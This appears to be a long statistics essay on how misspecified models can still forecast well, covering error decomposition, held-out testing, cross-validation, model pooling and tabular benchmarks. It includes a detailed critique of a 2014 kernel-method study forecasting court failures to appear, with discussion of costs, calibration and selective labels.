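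Buja and colleagues reply that their test checks only whether the usual standard error of a slope is wrong, not whether the model is misspecified in general. With 50 cases, the true standard error differed from the usual one by about 2% in the first simulation and 4.5% in the second, so the test should have rejected rarely, as it did. This answers the complaint about their test but does not refute the larger claim, because better tests for curvature exist.

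The first simulation suggests that an undetected error may be harmless when it is one smooth bend in one predictor. With 200 cases, the bend creates an approximation gap of about 0.02, while the noise has variance 1. Tukey's test misses the bend more than half the time, but a forecaster would hardly notice the difference. Freedman accepts that diagnostics work against such narrowly defined alternatives. The simulation does not show that undetected errors are also harmless in combinations of forty-one predictors. Davison and colleagues themselves say that nobody can use the data alone to check a model outside the region where the predictor values lie.

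An analyst who finds a bend can transform a variable, add a term or switch to another method, and different analysts will choose differently. Buja and colleagues warn that skilled analysts who refine their models in this way may contribute to results that others cannot reproduce. They also list reasons to keep a model after detecting an error, such as a preregistered analysis plan or the need to compare results with earlier studies. A forecaster has more freedom to refine a model, because they can check on held-out cases whether the changes helped.

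The econometrician Aris Spanos makes a stronger case for testing. Spanos (2023) quotes Fisher's demand in 1922 for "a rigorous and objective test of the adequacy" of an assumed population. *U-PHIL*, his reply to Wasserman, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that all models are wrong. A model may simplify reality, as every theory does, or it may rest on probabilistic assumptions under which the data could not have arisen. Spanos accepts simplification but thinks the second fault invalidates any conclusions. He thinks analysts can avoid it by testing each assumption until the data look like a typical product of the model, a condition he calls statistical adequacy.

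Spanos's main example comes from macroeconomics. Central banks use models built from theories of how households and firms behave, and defend them by saying they forecast about as well as the alternatives. Spanos says that those alternatives were misspecified too. When he built a statistically adequate model from the same data, it forecast the crisis years 2008 to 2010 well, while the errors of a typical central bank model were more than 20 times as large. If that is right, testing the assumptions led to much better forecasts. By the two-sided bound, it also proves that the central bank model was far from the true surface, but not that Spanos's own model was close to it. This assumes that the models used the same predictors and that the comparison reflects their expected errors.

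A statistically adequate model can still have a large gap. In the jagged court population, a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.4 would pass every test on 1,000 cases with no repeated values, because the responses look exactly like independent tosses of a biased coin. The model would be adequate in Spanos's sense and would support sound conclusions about the overall rate, but its gap would still be 0.24. *Phil 6334* (2014), a set of course notes on misspecification testing, describes validation as testing the model "against everything else". Freedman's result concerns this task, and the jagged surface is one of the alternatives the tests cannot exclude.

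Spanos also objects that weak assumptions are not necessarily safer than strong ones. An analyst can test whether a response follows a bell-shaped distribution, but some methods that avoid this assumption instead require an unknown density to have continuous derivatives up to the third order, which no finite sample can confirm. He cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that even a mean has no effective confidence interval without some limit on extreme values.

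The theorem does not affect a court whose responses are all 0 or 1, but the point about untestable assumptions does apply to smoothness. An analyst who reports a small gap because similar defendants must have similar probabilities is relying on a belief that the court's data cannot confirm. The court paper does not claim that the gap is small, since it treats the distance between its model and the true surface as unknown. It does assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and Freedman's 2009 paper gives independence as an example of an assumption that nobody can test against every alternative.

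## Why forecasts from a misspecified model can still be accurate

A court that doesn't know how far its formula is from the true surface can still find out how well the formula forecasts by comparing each forecast with the eventual outcome. The forecasts may be accurate, because the approximation gap is only one of three sources of error, and in a small sample it can be the least important.

### Noise, gap and estimation error

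Let f* be the best approximation in the chosen class, and f̂ the function that the court fitted to its sample. For new cases, the expected squared error of f̂ is

E(Y − f̂(X))² = E(Y − μ(X))² + E(μ(X) − f*(X))² + E(f*(X) − f̂(X))².

The terms on the right are the noise, the approximation gap of f*, and the mean squared estimation error. Only the estimation error depends on the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

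For linear models, the split is exact in every sample. The difference f* − f̂ is a linear function of the predictors, and the nonlinearity μ − f* averages zero when multiplied by any such function, so the cross term is zero. The same argument works for any class that contains all sums and multiples of its members, such as polynomials up to a given degree or trees with cells fixed in advance.

In the invented court population with failure rates of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45, the noise is 0.221 and the best line's gap is 0.0005. If the court fits the line to 100 defendants, estimation error adds about 0.0044 on average, more than eight times the gap. Estimation error falls to about the size of the gap at 850 defendants. With fewer defendants, estimating the best line perfectly would improve the forecasts more than reducing the gap by using the right formula.

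For other classes, the three terms may not add up to the actual error. If a class contains the average of any two of its members but not all their multiples, as with lines whose slope may not be negative, the actual error is at least the sum and may exceed it. If a class lacks some of those averages, the sum can be far too large. Suppose the court may only forecast 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone, and 49% of defendants fail to appear. The best forecast is 0, with a gap of 0.2401, while a forecast of 1 has a gap of 0.2601. The squared distance between the two forecasts is 1, but choosing the worse one adds only 0.02 to the error. Classes of logistic curves and of trees with data-chosen cells also lack some of these averages. For them, one can define the third term as the extra expected loss of f̂ over f*, which makes the split exact by definition and extends it to other losses.

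### Convergence, measurement and accuracy

The framework supports the claims that a misspecified model's fit converges to the best approximation and that the forecaster can measure the model's error honestly. It does not support the claim that this error is small. The three claims are easy to confuse, and someone who says that a wrong model "still works" may mean any of them.

*Interpreting uninterpretable predictors* (2021) proves that, for kernel methods, the fitted function converges to the function that minimizes the expected loss plus penalty, whether or not that function is μ. The proof assumes that the minimizer is unique, that the expected loss plus penalty varies continuously with the function, and that its sample counterpart approaches it uniformly over the whole class of functions.

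The proof also assumes that a joint distribution exists. Following a textbook by Bernardo and Smith, the paper calls a problem M-complete if a true model exists but is unavailable, and M-open if nobody can assume that one exists. Expected loss has no meaning in an M-open problem, so a forecaster can only compare the past records of different methods. The court paper rules out M-open problems by assuming a population P.

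Forecasts can converge and have a well-measured error without being accurate. Suppose a court records only the last digit of each defendant's file number. Its forecasts converge to the overall failure rate of 0.40, and a test set accurately measures their squared error at about 0.24, but they don't help distinguish one defendant from another. Forecasts from richer data can also be poor, as they were in the Fragile Families Challenge, which had thousands of variables.

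### Measuring error on held-out cases

Suppose a court has fitted a function that predicts whether each defendant will appear. It then draws m new cases independently from P and scores each forecast 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The scores are independent draws whose mean is the function's true error rate, so their average is an unbiased estimate of that rate. This holds whether the forecasts come from a careful model, a bad model or a clerk's guesses, provided the new cases did not influence them.

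An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a margin of error. For scores between 0 and 1,

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with m = 500 gives t = 0.061. A court that sees 30% errors in 500 test cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 24% and 36%. With 2,000 cases, the margin is 3 points. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 4 points for 500 cases, but Hoeffding's bound holds exactly for every P and sample size.

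The bound requires limits on the loss. If the response were the cost of a missed hearing and one case in 10,000 were extremely expensive, 500 test cases would probably include none of these, and the measured error would be much too low. The bound also requires independent cases from the population the forecaster cares about, which a court may not have if its defendants change from year to year.

### Why choosing a model needs its own data

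Testing many models on the same cases and picking the one with the lowest error rate tends to make that model look more accurate than it is. If 100 forecasters each toss a fair coin for every defendant, all have a true error rate of 50%, but on 500 cases the luckiest will typically be wrong only about 44% of the time. A court that picked this forecaster and reported the 44% would be misled by luck, because the forecaster would be wrong around 50% of the time on 500 fresh cases.

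Hoeffding's bound can account for the search. For all 100 observed rates to be within t of the true rates with 95% confidence, t must rise from 0.061 to 0.091. But this correction requires the court to count every model it tried, which is difficult when an analyst looks at the results, changes a setting and tries again. The court doesn't need this count if it tests the chosen model on fresh cases.

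This is why the court study kept separate data for fitting, choosing and testing. Berk and colleagues, whose kernel method has several settings to choose, found no practical alternative to splitting the sample. They accept that splitting makes every estimate less precise, because each part is smaller. They also say there is no clear statistical guidance on how large each part should be, though equal parts are often reasonable.

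### What cross-validation estimates

A court with 300 cases has too few to divide comfortably into three sets. Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing, but it is less clear what the resulting figure measures. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the function fitted to this sample from the average error of the functions that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size. Cross-validation is better at estimating the average error, although a court about to use its function wants to know the error of that function.

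They prove this for least squares when the linear model is correct and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. For given predictor values, the cross-validation estimate is then statistically independent of the fitted function's own error. For example, suppose a response has a Gaussian distribution with mean 10, and a forecaster predicts it with the sample average. If that average is 11, the forecasts will be too high by 1 on average. But leaving out each case in turn measures only how far the cases lie from one another, and in Gaussian data those distances carry no information about whether the sample average is too high. The cross-validation estimate is therefore the same, on average, whether the sample average is close to 10 or far from it.

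The same applies to a single split if the court tests a function on one part and then refits the model to all the cases. If the court instead keeps the function it tested, the test set measures that function's own error, though the function was fitted to fewer cases.

Margins of error are a bigger practical problem. Bates and colleagues simulated samples of 90 cases with 1,000 predictors, only four of which mattered. Their intervals for the error rate were meant to miss the true value 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. To reach 10%, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The usual formula makes them too narrow because it treats the cases' errors as independent, even though each case helps to fit the functions that forecast the others. A nested version of cross-validation, which estimates the extra variance, brought the miss rate close to the intended level in many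 of their examples.

Cross-validation is still useful for choosing between models. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models is in some sense statistically easier than estimating the error of either. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 forecasting methods on 51 datasets and found that all of them performed much worse with a single held-out part than with eight-fold cross-validation.

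### When the wrong model forecasts better

Suppose the predictors X₁ and X₂ are independent with standard Gaussian distributions, and that

Y = β₁X₁ + 0.2X₂ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. A linear model with both predictors and no intercept is correct. A model that uses only X₁ cannot reproduce the surface, and its gap is 0.2² = 0.04. For this smaller model the missing term acts as extra noise, so its estimation error is 1.04/(n − 2), compared with 2/(n − 3) for the full model.

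| Cases | Predictors used | Noise | Gap | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both | 1 | 0 | 0.118 | 1.118 |
| 20 | X₁ only | 1 | 0.040 | 0.058 | 1.098 |
| 200 | Both | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 200 | X₁ only | 1 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 1.045 |

With 20 cases, the wrong model forecasts better because it avoids estimating a coefficient that so few cases cannot estimate precisely. The two models forecast equally well at 28 cases, and beyond that the correct model is more accurate. As a rough rule, leaving out an independent predictor with variance 1 improves forecasts as long as its coefficient is smaller than σ/√n.

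A model with the wrong formula can forecast better than the correct one, just as a model with a missing predictor can. In the earlier court population, the correct model requires estimating three group averages, while the line requires estimating two coefficients. With 100 defendants, the averages add about 0.0068 to the noise, and the line adds about 0.0049, including the gap between the line and the true averages. With more than about 450 defendants, the averages forecast better.

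In both examples, the wrong model's advantage comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. A wrong model with as many coefficients as the correct one would still have approximation error, with no obvious reduction in estimation error to offset it. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which model is wrong, because they can compare the models on held-out cases, although detecting a difference of 0.02 in expected squared error may take a great many cases.

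*Interpreting uninterpretable predictors* compares a "provisionally true" model, every part of which corresponds to something real, with a function chosen only for its accuracy. The model often forecasts substantially worse, and the paper calls the difference the "cost of modelling". Like Breiman, it recommends starting with accuracy, then looking for an interpretable model that forecasts almost as well.

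### Competing only with the best in the class

Computer scientists call learning "agnostic" when it does not assume that the class contains the truth. Given enough cases, an agnostic learning method must, with high probability, produce a function that is nearly as good as the best in its class, for every distribution P.

For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality shows how this works. Take K yes-or-no forecasting rules and n cases, and choose the rule with the fewest errors in the sample. With 95% confidence, every rule's observed error rate is within t of its true rate, where

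t = √(ln(40K)/(2n)).

The chosen rule's true rate is at most its observed rate plus t. Its observed rate is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most the best rule's true rate plus t. The chosen rule's true rate is therefore within 2t of the best rule's. With 10,000 cases, 2t is 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 5.9 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many rules weakens the guarantee only slightly.

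The guarantee is relative to the best rule in the class. If the best of the thousand rules is wrong 45% of the time, the method may choose one that is wrong 49% of the time and still meet the guarantee. A larger class may contain a better rule, but finding it takes more cases. The same limitation applies to the court paper's goal of making the most accurate forecasts possible.

### Pooling wrong models

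A forecaster with several wrong models doesn't have to choose one. Under squared error, the average of two forecasts f and g has an expected loss of

½R(f) + ½R(g) − ¼E(f − g)²,

where R is the expected loss of each. If both have a loss of 0.80 and their mean squared difference is 0.08, the average has a loss of 0.78. The more two equally good models disagree, the more averaging helps.

How to weight the models depends on whether the forecaster thinks one of them is true. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability, given the data, that it is the correct one. Suppose 55% of cases have a response of 1, one model always gives a probability of 0.8, and the other always gives 0.2. After 100 cases with 55 ones, the data favour the first model by 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A forecaster who gave the models equal weight at the start will then forecast almost exactly 0.8,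 although both models are wrong. A pool instead uses the weights that forecast best. With weights of 7/12 and 5/12, it gives the correct probability of 0.55. Its average log score, which is minus the logarithmic loss, is −0.69, compared with −0.85 for the first model alone.

Geweke and Amisano (2012), in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, compared pooling with Bayesian model averaging on quarterly postwar US economic data. They pooled three models: one built from economic theory; a vector autoregression, which forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them; and a dynamic factor model, which explains many series by a few common influences. The pool had a substantially better log score than Bayesian model averaging. In a different setting, Erickson and colleagues simulated an ensemble of all their methods, which outperformed each individual method.

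### When trusting the model harms the forecasts

Bayesian model averaging only wasted information in the coin example. But Grünwald and van Ommen found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014, revised version published 2017) that Bayesian forecasts can go badly wrong even when the model class contains the true surface.

In the simulations, the response is 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise, and the forecaster averages over linear models with up to 50 or 100 predictors. All the models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This assumption holds in one version of the experiment. In the other, a coin toss for each case makes about half of them "easy", with predictors and response all exactly zero, so they lie exactly on the true surface. The remaining cases have noise with twice the variance used in the first version.

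Standard Bayesian forecasts were excellent in the version with a correct model and dismal in the misspecified version. As cases accumulated there, the method gave more and more weight to models full of irrelevant predictors, and it overstated its accuracy. The forecasts eventually recovered, but much later with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. With a correct model, the extra candidates made almost no difference.

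This happens because Bayesian updating depends on logarithmic loss. When all the predictors are zero, every linear function with an intercept near zero forecasts nearly the same value. The forecasts in a mixture of many such functions are therefore close together at these easy cases and spread out elsewhere. This lets the mixture imitate noise that varies in size in the same way, which no single model in the class can do. The mixture gets a better log score than the best single model, but its irrelevant predictors make its forecasts of Y worse under squared error.

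Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before combining it with the prior. A value below 1 gives the data less weight. Their SafeBayes method chooses η by checking how well the resulting distributions would have forecast each case from the ones before it. It scores individual models drawn from the distribution because a mixture of them could score well by imitating the noise. SafeBayes did nearly as well as standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was misspecified. In a related experiment with a single large model, ordinary cross-validation behaved much like SafeBayes when it used squared error, but it did not work with the log score. This supports cross-validating with squared error when the goal is to keep squared error low.

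Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil" and that nobody yet knew how often such failures occur in real data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes more predictable behavior for models with a fixed number of parameters. Under regularity conditions, the Bayesian distribution settles around the parameter value closest to P under the log loss, as maximum likelihood does, but its spread no longer measures the uncertainty correctly. Collecting more data generally doesn't fix the misspecification. Jewson reviews many ways of setting the learning rate, as well as methods that replace the likelihood with another loss. In one such method, Jiang and Tanner (2008) used the classification error itself in logistic regression and proved that this improved forecasts under misspecification.

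### Current practice on small tables of data

Recent comparisons show how much the choice of model class matters in practice. The main candidates are linear models, combinations of many decision trees, and pretrained tabular models. A boosted tree method adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. A pretrained model such as TabPFN is a neural network that has already learned to forecast from many artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and forecasts the missing responses without further fitting.

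Both sets of ratings below use the Elo system from chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets out of eleven. In the 2025 comparison, Erickson and colleagues fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, gives ratings for the 36 smallest datasets from that comparison, which have between 500 and 10,000 training rows. The linear and boosted methods all had tuned settings, and each averaged several versions of its model. Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so they are comparable only within a column.

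| Method | Erickson and colleagues, 51 datasets | Prior Labs, 36 small datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | not listed |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 1311 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 1349 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 1372 |
| TabPFN | 1414 (version 2) | 1796 (version 3.5) |

The linear models did worse than even the default random forest. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error 31% below that of the linear models and 8% below LightGBM's. TabPFN's 2025 rating understates its strength on small tables, because version 2 could not handle the larger ones and was assigned the random forest's results on those. On the 33 datasets it could handle, it already led by a wide margin.

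A model can earn a high rating through small improvements, because the rating depends on how often it wins, not by how much. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 won on 13, but its average advantage was only 0.015 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a borrower who defaults above one who doesn't. The relative advantage also shrank as the datasets grew.

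Results on medical data are similar. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset, and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart disease dataset. XGBoost scored higher on two intensive-care datasets, with 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 methods on a wider range of 142 datasets. Pretrained models were significantly better than all other methods on half of the datasets and matched the best of the others on another 20%. They were significantly more likely to fall behind when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or when the task required forecasts for groups absent from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital. In September, Prior Labs reported that version 3.5 had narrowed both gaps and matched the best tuned conventional methods on grouped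 datasets with up to 100,000 rows.

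## A worked case: forecasting failures to appear in court

The 2014 court study also compared a conventional model with a flexible one on a small table of data. Berk and colleagues started with arraignments in one metropolitan area that led to a defendant's release between January 2007 and November 2010. They dropped a few cases with serious gaps in the records. They also dropped defendants who went to prison after the arraignment or spent at least 18 of the next 24 months in jail, since these people had almost no opportunity to miss a hearing. This left 175,361 release decisions, and about 40% of the people due in court failed to appear.

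The 41 predictors included age, gender, current charges, earlier charges as a juvenile and as an adult, and earlier failures to appear, but almost nothing on the everyday reasons people miss court. A judge couldn't know one predictor, the length of the follow-up period, at arraignment unless it was the same for everyone.

Berk and colleagues used only 1,500 of the cases, drawn at random, because they wanted a method for courts with little data, such as specialized courts that hear a few hundred firearm or drug cases a year. They randomly split these cases into three sets of 500.

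### From records to similarities

For the conventional model, they began with a logistic regression on all 41 predictors. They removed predictors one at a time as long as this improved a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra coefficient. Seventeen predictors remained. They then estimated the coefficients on the second set of cases and tested the model on the third.

The flexible model uses a kernel to measure how similar each defendant is to the others on file. The paper illustrates the calculation with three cases and five predictors:

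| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Predictor 4 | Predictor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The study's ANOVA kernel compares two cases x and x' as

k(x, x') = (Σ exp(−γ(xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²))^d,

where the sum runs over the predictors. Each predictor contributes 1 if the two cases have the same value, and less the further apart they are. Take γ = 0.01 and d = 2. Cases 2 and 3 differ by 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the five terms are 0.961, 1, 0.990, 1 and 0.990. They add up to 4.941, and squaring the sum gives 24.41. A case compared with itself scores 5² = 25. Here is the full kernel matrix, after correcting a misprint in one entry:

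| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 25.00 | 22.88 | 22.16 |
| Case 2 | 22.88 | 25.00 | 24.41 |
| Case 3 | 22.16 | 24.41 | 25.00 |

Squaring the sum creates products of terms for different predictors, and such a product is large only if the two cases are alike on both. A model that uses the kernel can therefore respond to combinations, such as an old drug charge in a young defendant, without the analyst having to list them. With d = 3, it can respond to combinations of three predictors. γ sets how quickly the similarity score falls as two cases differ more. At γ = 3, the score falls to 4.4 for cases 2 and 3 and to 0.02 for cases 1 and 2. The model can then follow finer detail in the surface, but it also fits more of the sample's chance features.

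A simpler kernel for two predictors shows why similarities can replace a long list of transformed predictors. Multiplying out (x₁x₁' + x₂x₂')² gives

x₁²x₁'² + 2x₁x₂x₁'x₂' + x₂²x₂'².

An analyst would get the same number by expanding each record into x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂², multiplying the matching entries of the two records, and adding the products. The kernel gives that number without the expansion. This shortcut, called the kernel trick, matters for the ANOVA kernel because the expanded list for that kernel can be infinitely long.

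With 500 training cases, the kernel matrix has 500 columns, enough for a regression to fit the training outcomes perfectly. Berk and colleagues therefore applied principal components analysis, which replaces the columns with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much variance each captures. In the toy example, the first component of the centred matrix captures 86% of the variance. It gives the three cases scores of 1.44, −0.52 and −0.92, so it mainly separates case 1 from the other two. The forecasting model is a logistic regression on the leading components. To forecast for a new defendant, the court has to compute her similarity to each of the 500 people in the training data, so it must keep their records.

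The main candidates were four kernels, with γ at 0.1 or 3 and d at 2 or 3. For each kernel, Berk and colleagues built models with enough components to capture 30% of the variance, then 35%, and so on up to 95%, for a total of 56 models. They chose among these using the second set of cases.

### The test results

The area was short of jail space, so Berk and colleagues provisionally set the cost of a false alarm at 2 and the cost of a missed failure at 1. A false alarm is a forecast that someone will stay away when she would have come. For the stepwise model, they flagged a defendant as a likely failure only if the fitted value exceeded 0.67. For the kernel model, they built the costs into the fitting by giving double weight to training cases in which the defendant had appeared. The results on the third set were:

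| | Stepwise model | Kernel model |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared, not flagged | 300 | 239 |
| Appeared, flagged (false alarm) | 2 | 57 |
| Failed, not flagged (missed failure) | 192 | 141 |
| Failed, flagged | 6 | 67 |
| Total cases | 500 | 504 |
| Total errors | 194 | 198 |
| Cost of errors | 196 | 255 |

The kernel counts add up to 504, although the test set had 500 cases. The last cell is listed as 67, but the percentages in the paper fit 63 better, and 63 would bring the total to 500. The two columns would still give different numbers of people who failed to appear in the same test set, but the number of errors does not depend on that cell.

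The kernel model and the logistic regression made almost the same number of errors, although according to the paper's abstract the kernel approach "forecasts far more accurately than stepwise logistic regression". The kernel model caught more of the failures to appear, about 31% against 3%, but at the study's own costs its errors cost 30% more. Flagging nobody would also have had a lower cost than using the kernel model, at 208 on the kernel model's own counts.

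The stepwise model flagged only eight people because few of its fitted values were high; half lay between 0.30 and 0.42. Given how the two kinds of error are weighted, flagging almost nobody is right when almost nobody seems to have more than a two-thirds chance of failing to appear. But it makes the two models hard to compare, since a method that flags 124 people will nearly always catch more failures than one that flags eight. With a threshold of 0.42, the stepwise model would have flagged about 125 people. To compare the models fairly, we would need to know whether more or fewer than 67 of those people failed to appear, which the published tables do not show.

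The kernel forecasts are informative, but only weakly. Of the people the model flagged, 54% failed to appear, compared with 37% of the rest. The difference of 17 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But forecasting 0.54 for the flagged group and 0.37 for the rest reduces the squared error by only about 2% compared with forecasting the average for everyone. Berk and colleagues could have measured this far more precisely, because they had another 173,861 cases with known outcomes that they did not use.

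They argue that even a small improvement matters in a court system that arraigns more than 50,000 people a year. Lowering the failure rate from 40% to 37% would mean about 1,500 fewer failures to appear. That calculation assumes the court still releases all 50,000. If the test table is representative and the court held everyone the model flagged, it would hold about 12,300 people a year. About 6,600 of them would otherwise have missed a hearing, and about 5,700 would have appeared.

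### Matching a ratio and minimizing a cost

The kernel model has a high cost because of how Berk and colleagues chose it. They first rejected every model that did not produce about two missed failures for each false alarm in the second set, reasoning that false alarms were the more serious error and should be half as common. They then looked for a low total cost, and finally for a small number of components. They noticed that models with far fewer components forecast substantially better, but called them unacceptable because their balance of errors did not reflect the court's preferences.

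The cost ratio is the number of missed failures the court would accept to avoid one more false alarm. It sets the two-thirds threshold, but the number of errors of each kind also depends on how well the data distinguish defendants who will fail to appear from those who won't. Suppose a forecaster knows only that 40% of 500 defendants will fail, and flags people at random. To get two missed failures per false alarm, she must flag a quarter of them. This produces 75 false alarms and 150 missed failures, for a cost of 300 with false alarms counted double. Flagging nobody would cost 200. The kernel model also flagged about a quarter of the defendants, and its cost was 255.

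If the court wanted that balance of errors for its own sake, or had already decided to hold a quarter of all defendants, it could reasonably use the rule to get the most accurate forecasts that met the condition. But the study presents the ratio as a statement about costs, and keeping the cost of errors low is a different goal.

In a revision dated January 2015, Berk and colleagues turned to 596 people charged with drug possession and reversed the cost ratio, treating a missed failure to appear as twice as bad as a false alarm. They now stressed that defendants who skip court may never answer the charges. This reversal lowers the probability threshold for flagging someone from two thirds to one third.

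In the 2014 table, both groups have a failure rate above one third, so flagging everyone would be the best policy under the reversed costs. Under the original costs, the best policy is to flag no one. Flagging the riskier group creates 57 false alarms and avoids 67 missed failures, which is worthwhile if the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to that of a missed failure is below 67/57, or 1.18. Flagging the other group as well would be worthwhile only if the ratio were below 141/239, or 0.59. The division into two groups is therefore useful only when the ratio is between 0.59 and 1.18. A different split of the same fitted values might be useful at other costs.

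### Whether the fitted values are probabilities

Forecasts are calibrated if 30% of the cases with a forecast of 0.3 turn out to have a response of 1, and the same holds for every other forecast value. A court needs calibrated forecasts to apply a threshold such as two thirds.

In the 2014 version, Berk and colleagues say that the kernel model's fitted values can be treated as probabilities, unlike the stepwise model's, because the kernel model's values are asymptotically unbiased estimates of an approximation to the true surface. This means that their average error disappears as the sample grows, but that error is measured from the approximation, not from the true probability. The stepwise model's fitted values also estimate a best approximation, so the argument cannot justify treating only the kernel model's values as probabilities.

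Case weighting creates a second problem. Counting every appearance twice halves the odds of failure in the data that the model sees. If p is the true probability, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly gives

q = p/(2 − p).

A defendant with a probability of 0.40 therefore gets a fitted value of 0.25, and one with a probability of two thirds gets 0.50. The court could undo the weighting by calculating p = 2q/(1 + q), but only if q is correct for the weighted data.

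The test table casts doubt on that. If the model flags everyone with a fitted value above the usual 0.50, and the values are correct for the weighted data, then everyone it flags has more than a two-thirds chance of failing to appear. Only 54% of them did, which is nearly three standard errors too low. The kernel model's fitted values were much more spread out than the stepwise model's. Berk and colleagues took this as a sign that the kernel model discriminated better between defendants, but overfitting the training data also produces widely spread values.

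Miscalibration is easier to repair than a lack of information. The court can group held-out cases by their fitted values and record how many people in each group failed to appear. From the test table, it could tell a judge that about 54% of people with a flag fail to appear, give or take 9 percentage points, and about 37% of people without one, give or take 5. These figures don't depend on a correct model or on any assumption about the weights. They are group averages, so they don't show how risk varies within each group.

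### The defendants nobody released

These failure rates describe only people whom a judge released. Berk and colleagues define their population that way because nobody can learn whether a defendant who was in jail on the court date would otherwise have appeared. But a judge deciding whom to release needs forecasts for everyone at arraignment. Earlier human decisions determine which outcomes the data contain, a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

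*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X), where D = 1 means the judge released the defendant. The two probabilities are equal if judges decide using only the recorded predictors, but they generally differ if judges also respond to something relevant that the file omits.

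The invented population from earlier had 300 defendants, each with one missed hearing. The 150 with transport failed to appear 30% of the time, and the 150 without it failed 50% of the time. Suppose the judge asks about transport but nobody records the answer. She releases all 150 defendants with transport and 50 of those without, chosen at random. Of these 200 people, 45 + 25 = 70 fail to appear, a rate of 35%, whereas the rate if all 300 were released would be 40%. A forecaster who trains a model on the released defendants and tests it on others like them will find that 35% is correct. If the court then relies on the model to release the remaining 100 people, none of whom have transport, half of them will fail to appear.

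The court's file alone cannot reveal this error. It shows 70 failures among 200 released defendants and nothing about the 100 who were detained, so the rate for all 300 could be anywhere from 23%, if all the detained defendants would have appeared, to 57%, if none would. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives partial results of this general kind for cases where the judge sees more than the algorithm. It obtains single answers by assuming that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that people with every kind of record have some chance of release. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) makes a weaker assumption, which limits how much the unrecorded factors can matter. If the court assumed that between 35% and 60% of the detained defendants would have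 failed to appear, the range for all 300 would shrink to 35–43%.

Differences between judges offer another way to compare the algorithm with human decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, starts with the people released by a lenient judge. Suppose she releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 80. The analyst uses the algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and imagines detaining them. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so the analyst can compare their failure rate with that of the stricter judge's 80. The comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases more or less at random. The method can evaluate only additional detentions, because there is no record of what the people detained by the lenient judge would have done if released.

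*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed the same problem by simulating release policies based on an algorithm's forecasts. It estimated that these policies could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These gains are much larger than any in the 2014 test table, but they come from replacing judges' decisions, whereas the court study compared two models on people judges had already released. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

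In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) also used the nearly random assignment of judges in New York. They found that correcting for the missing outcomes made the algorithms' predictions more accurate and removed the measured discrimination between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This suggests that distortion from selective labels can affect forecasts in practice.

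Some defendants are never released, because no judge would release them or because the law does not allow it, so their outcomes remain unobserved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposal to assume a bad outcome when several decision-makers consistently refuse release. This fills in the missing outcomes with the judges' own opinion, so the completed data can no longer be used to check whether the judges were wrong. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

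### Recent evidence on pretrial forecasts

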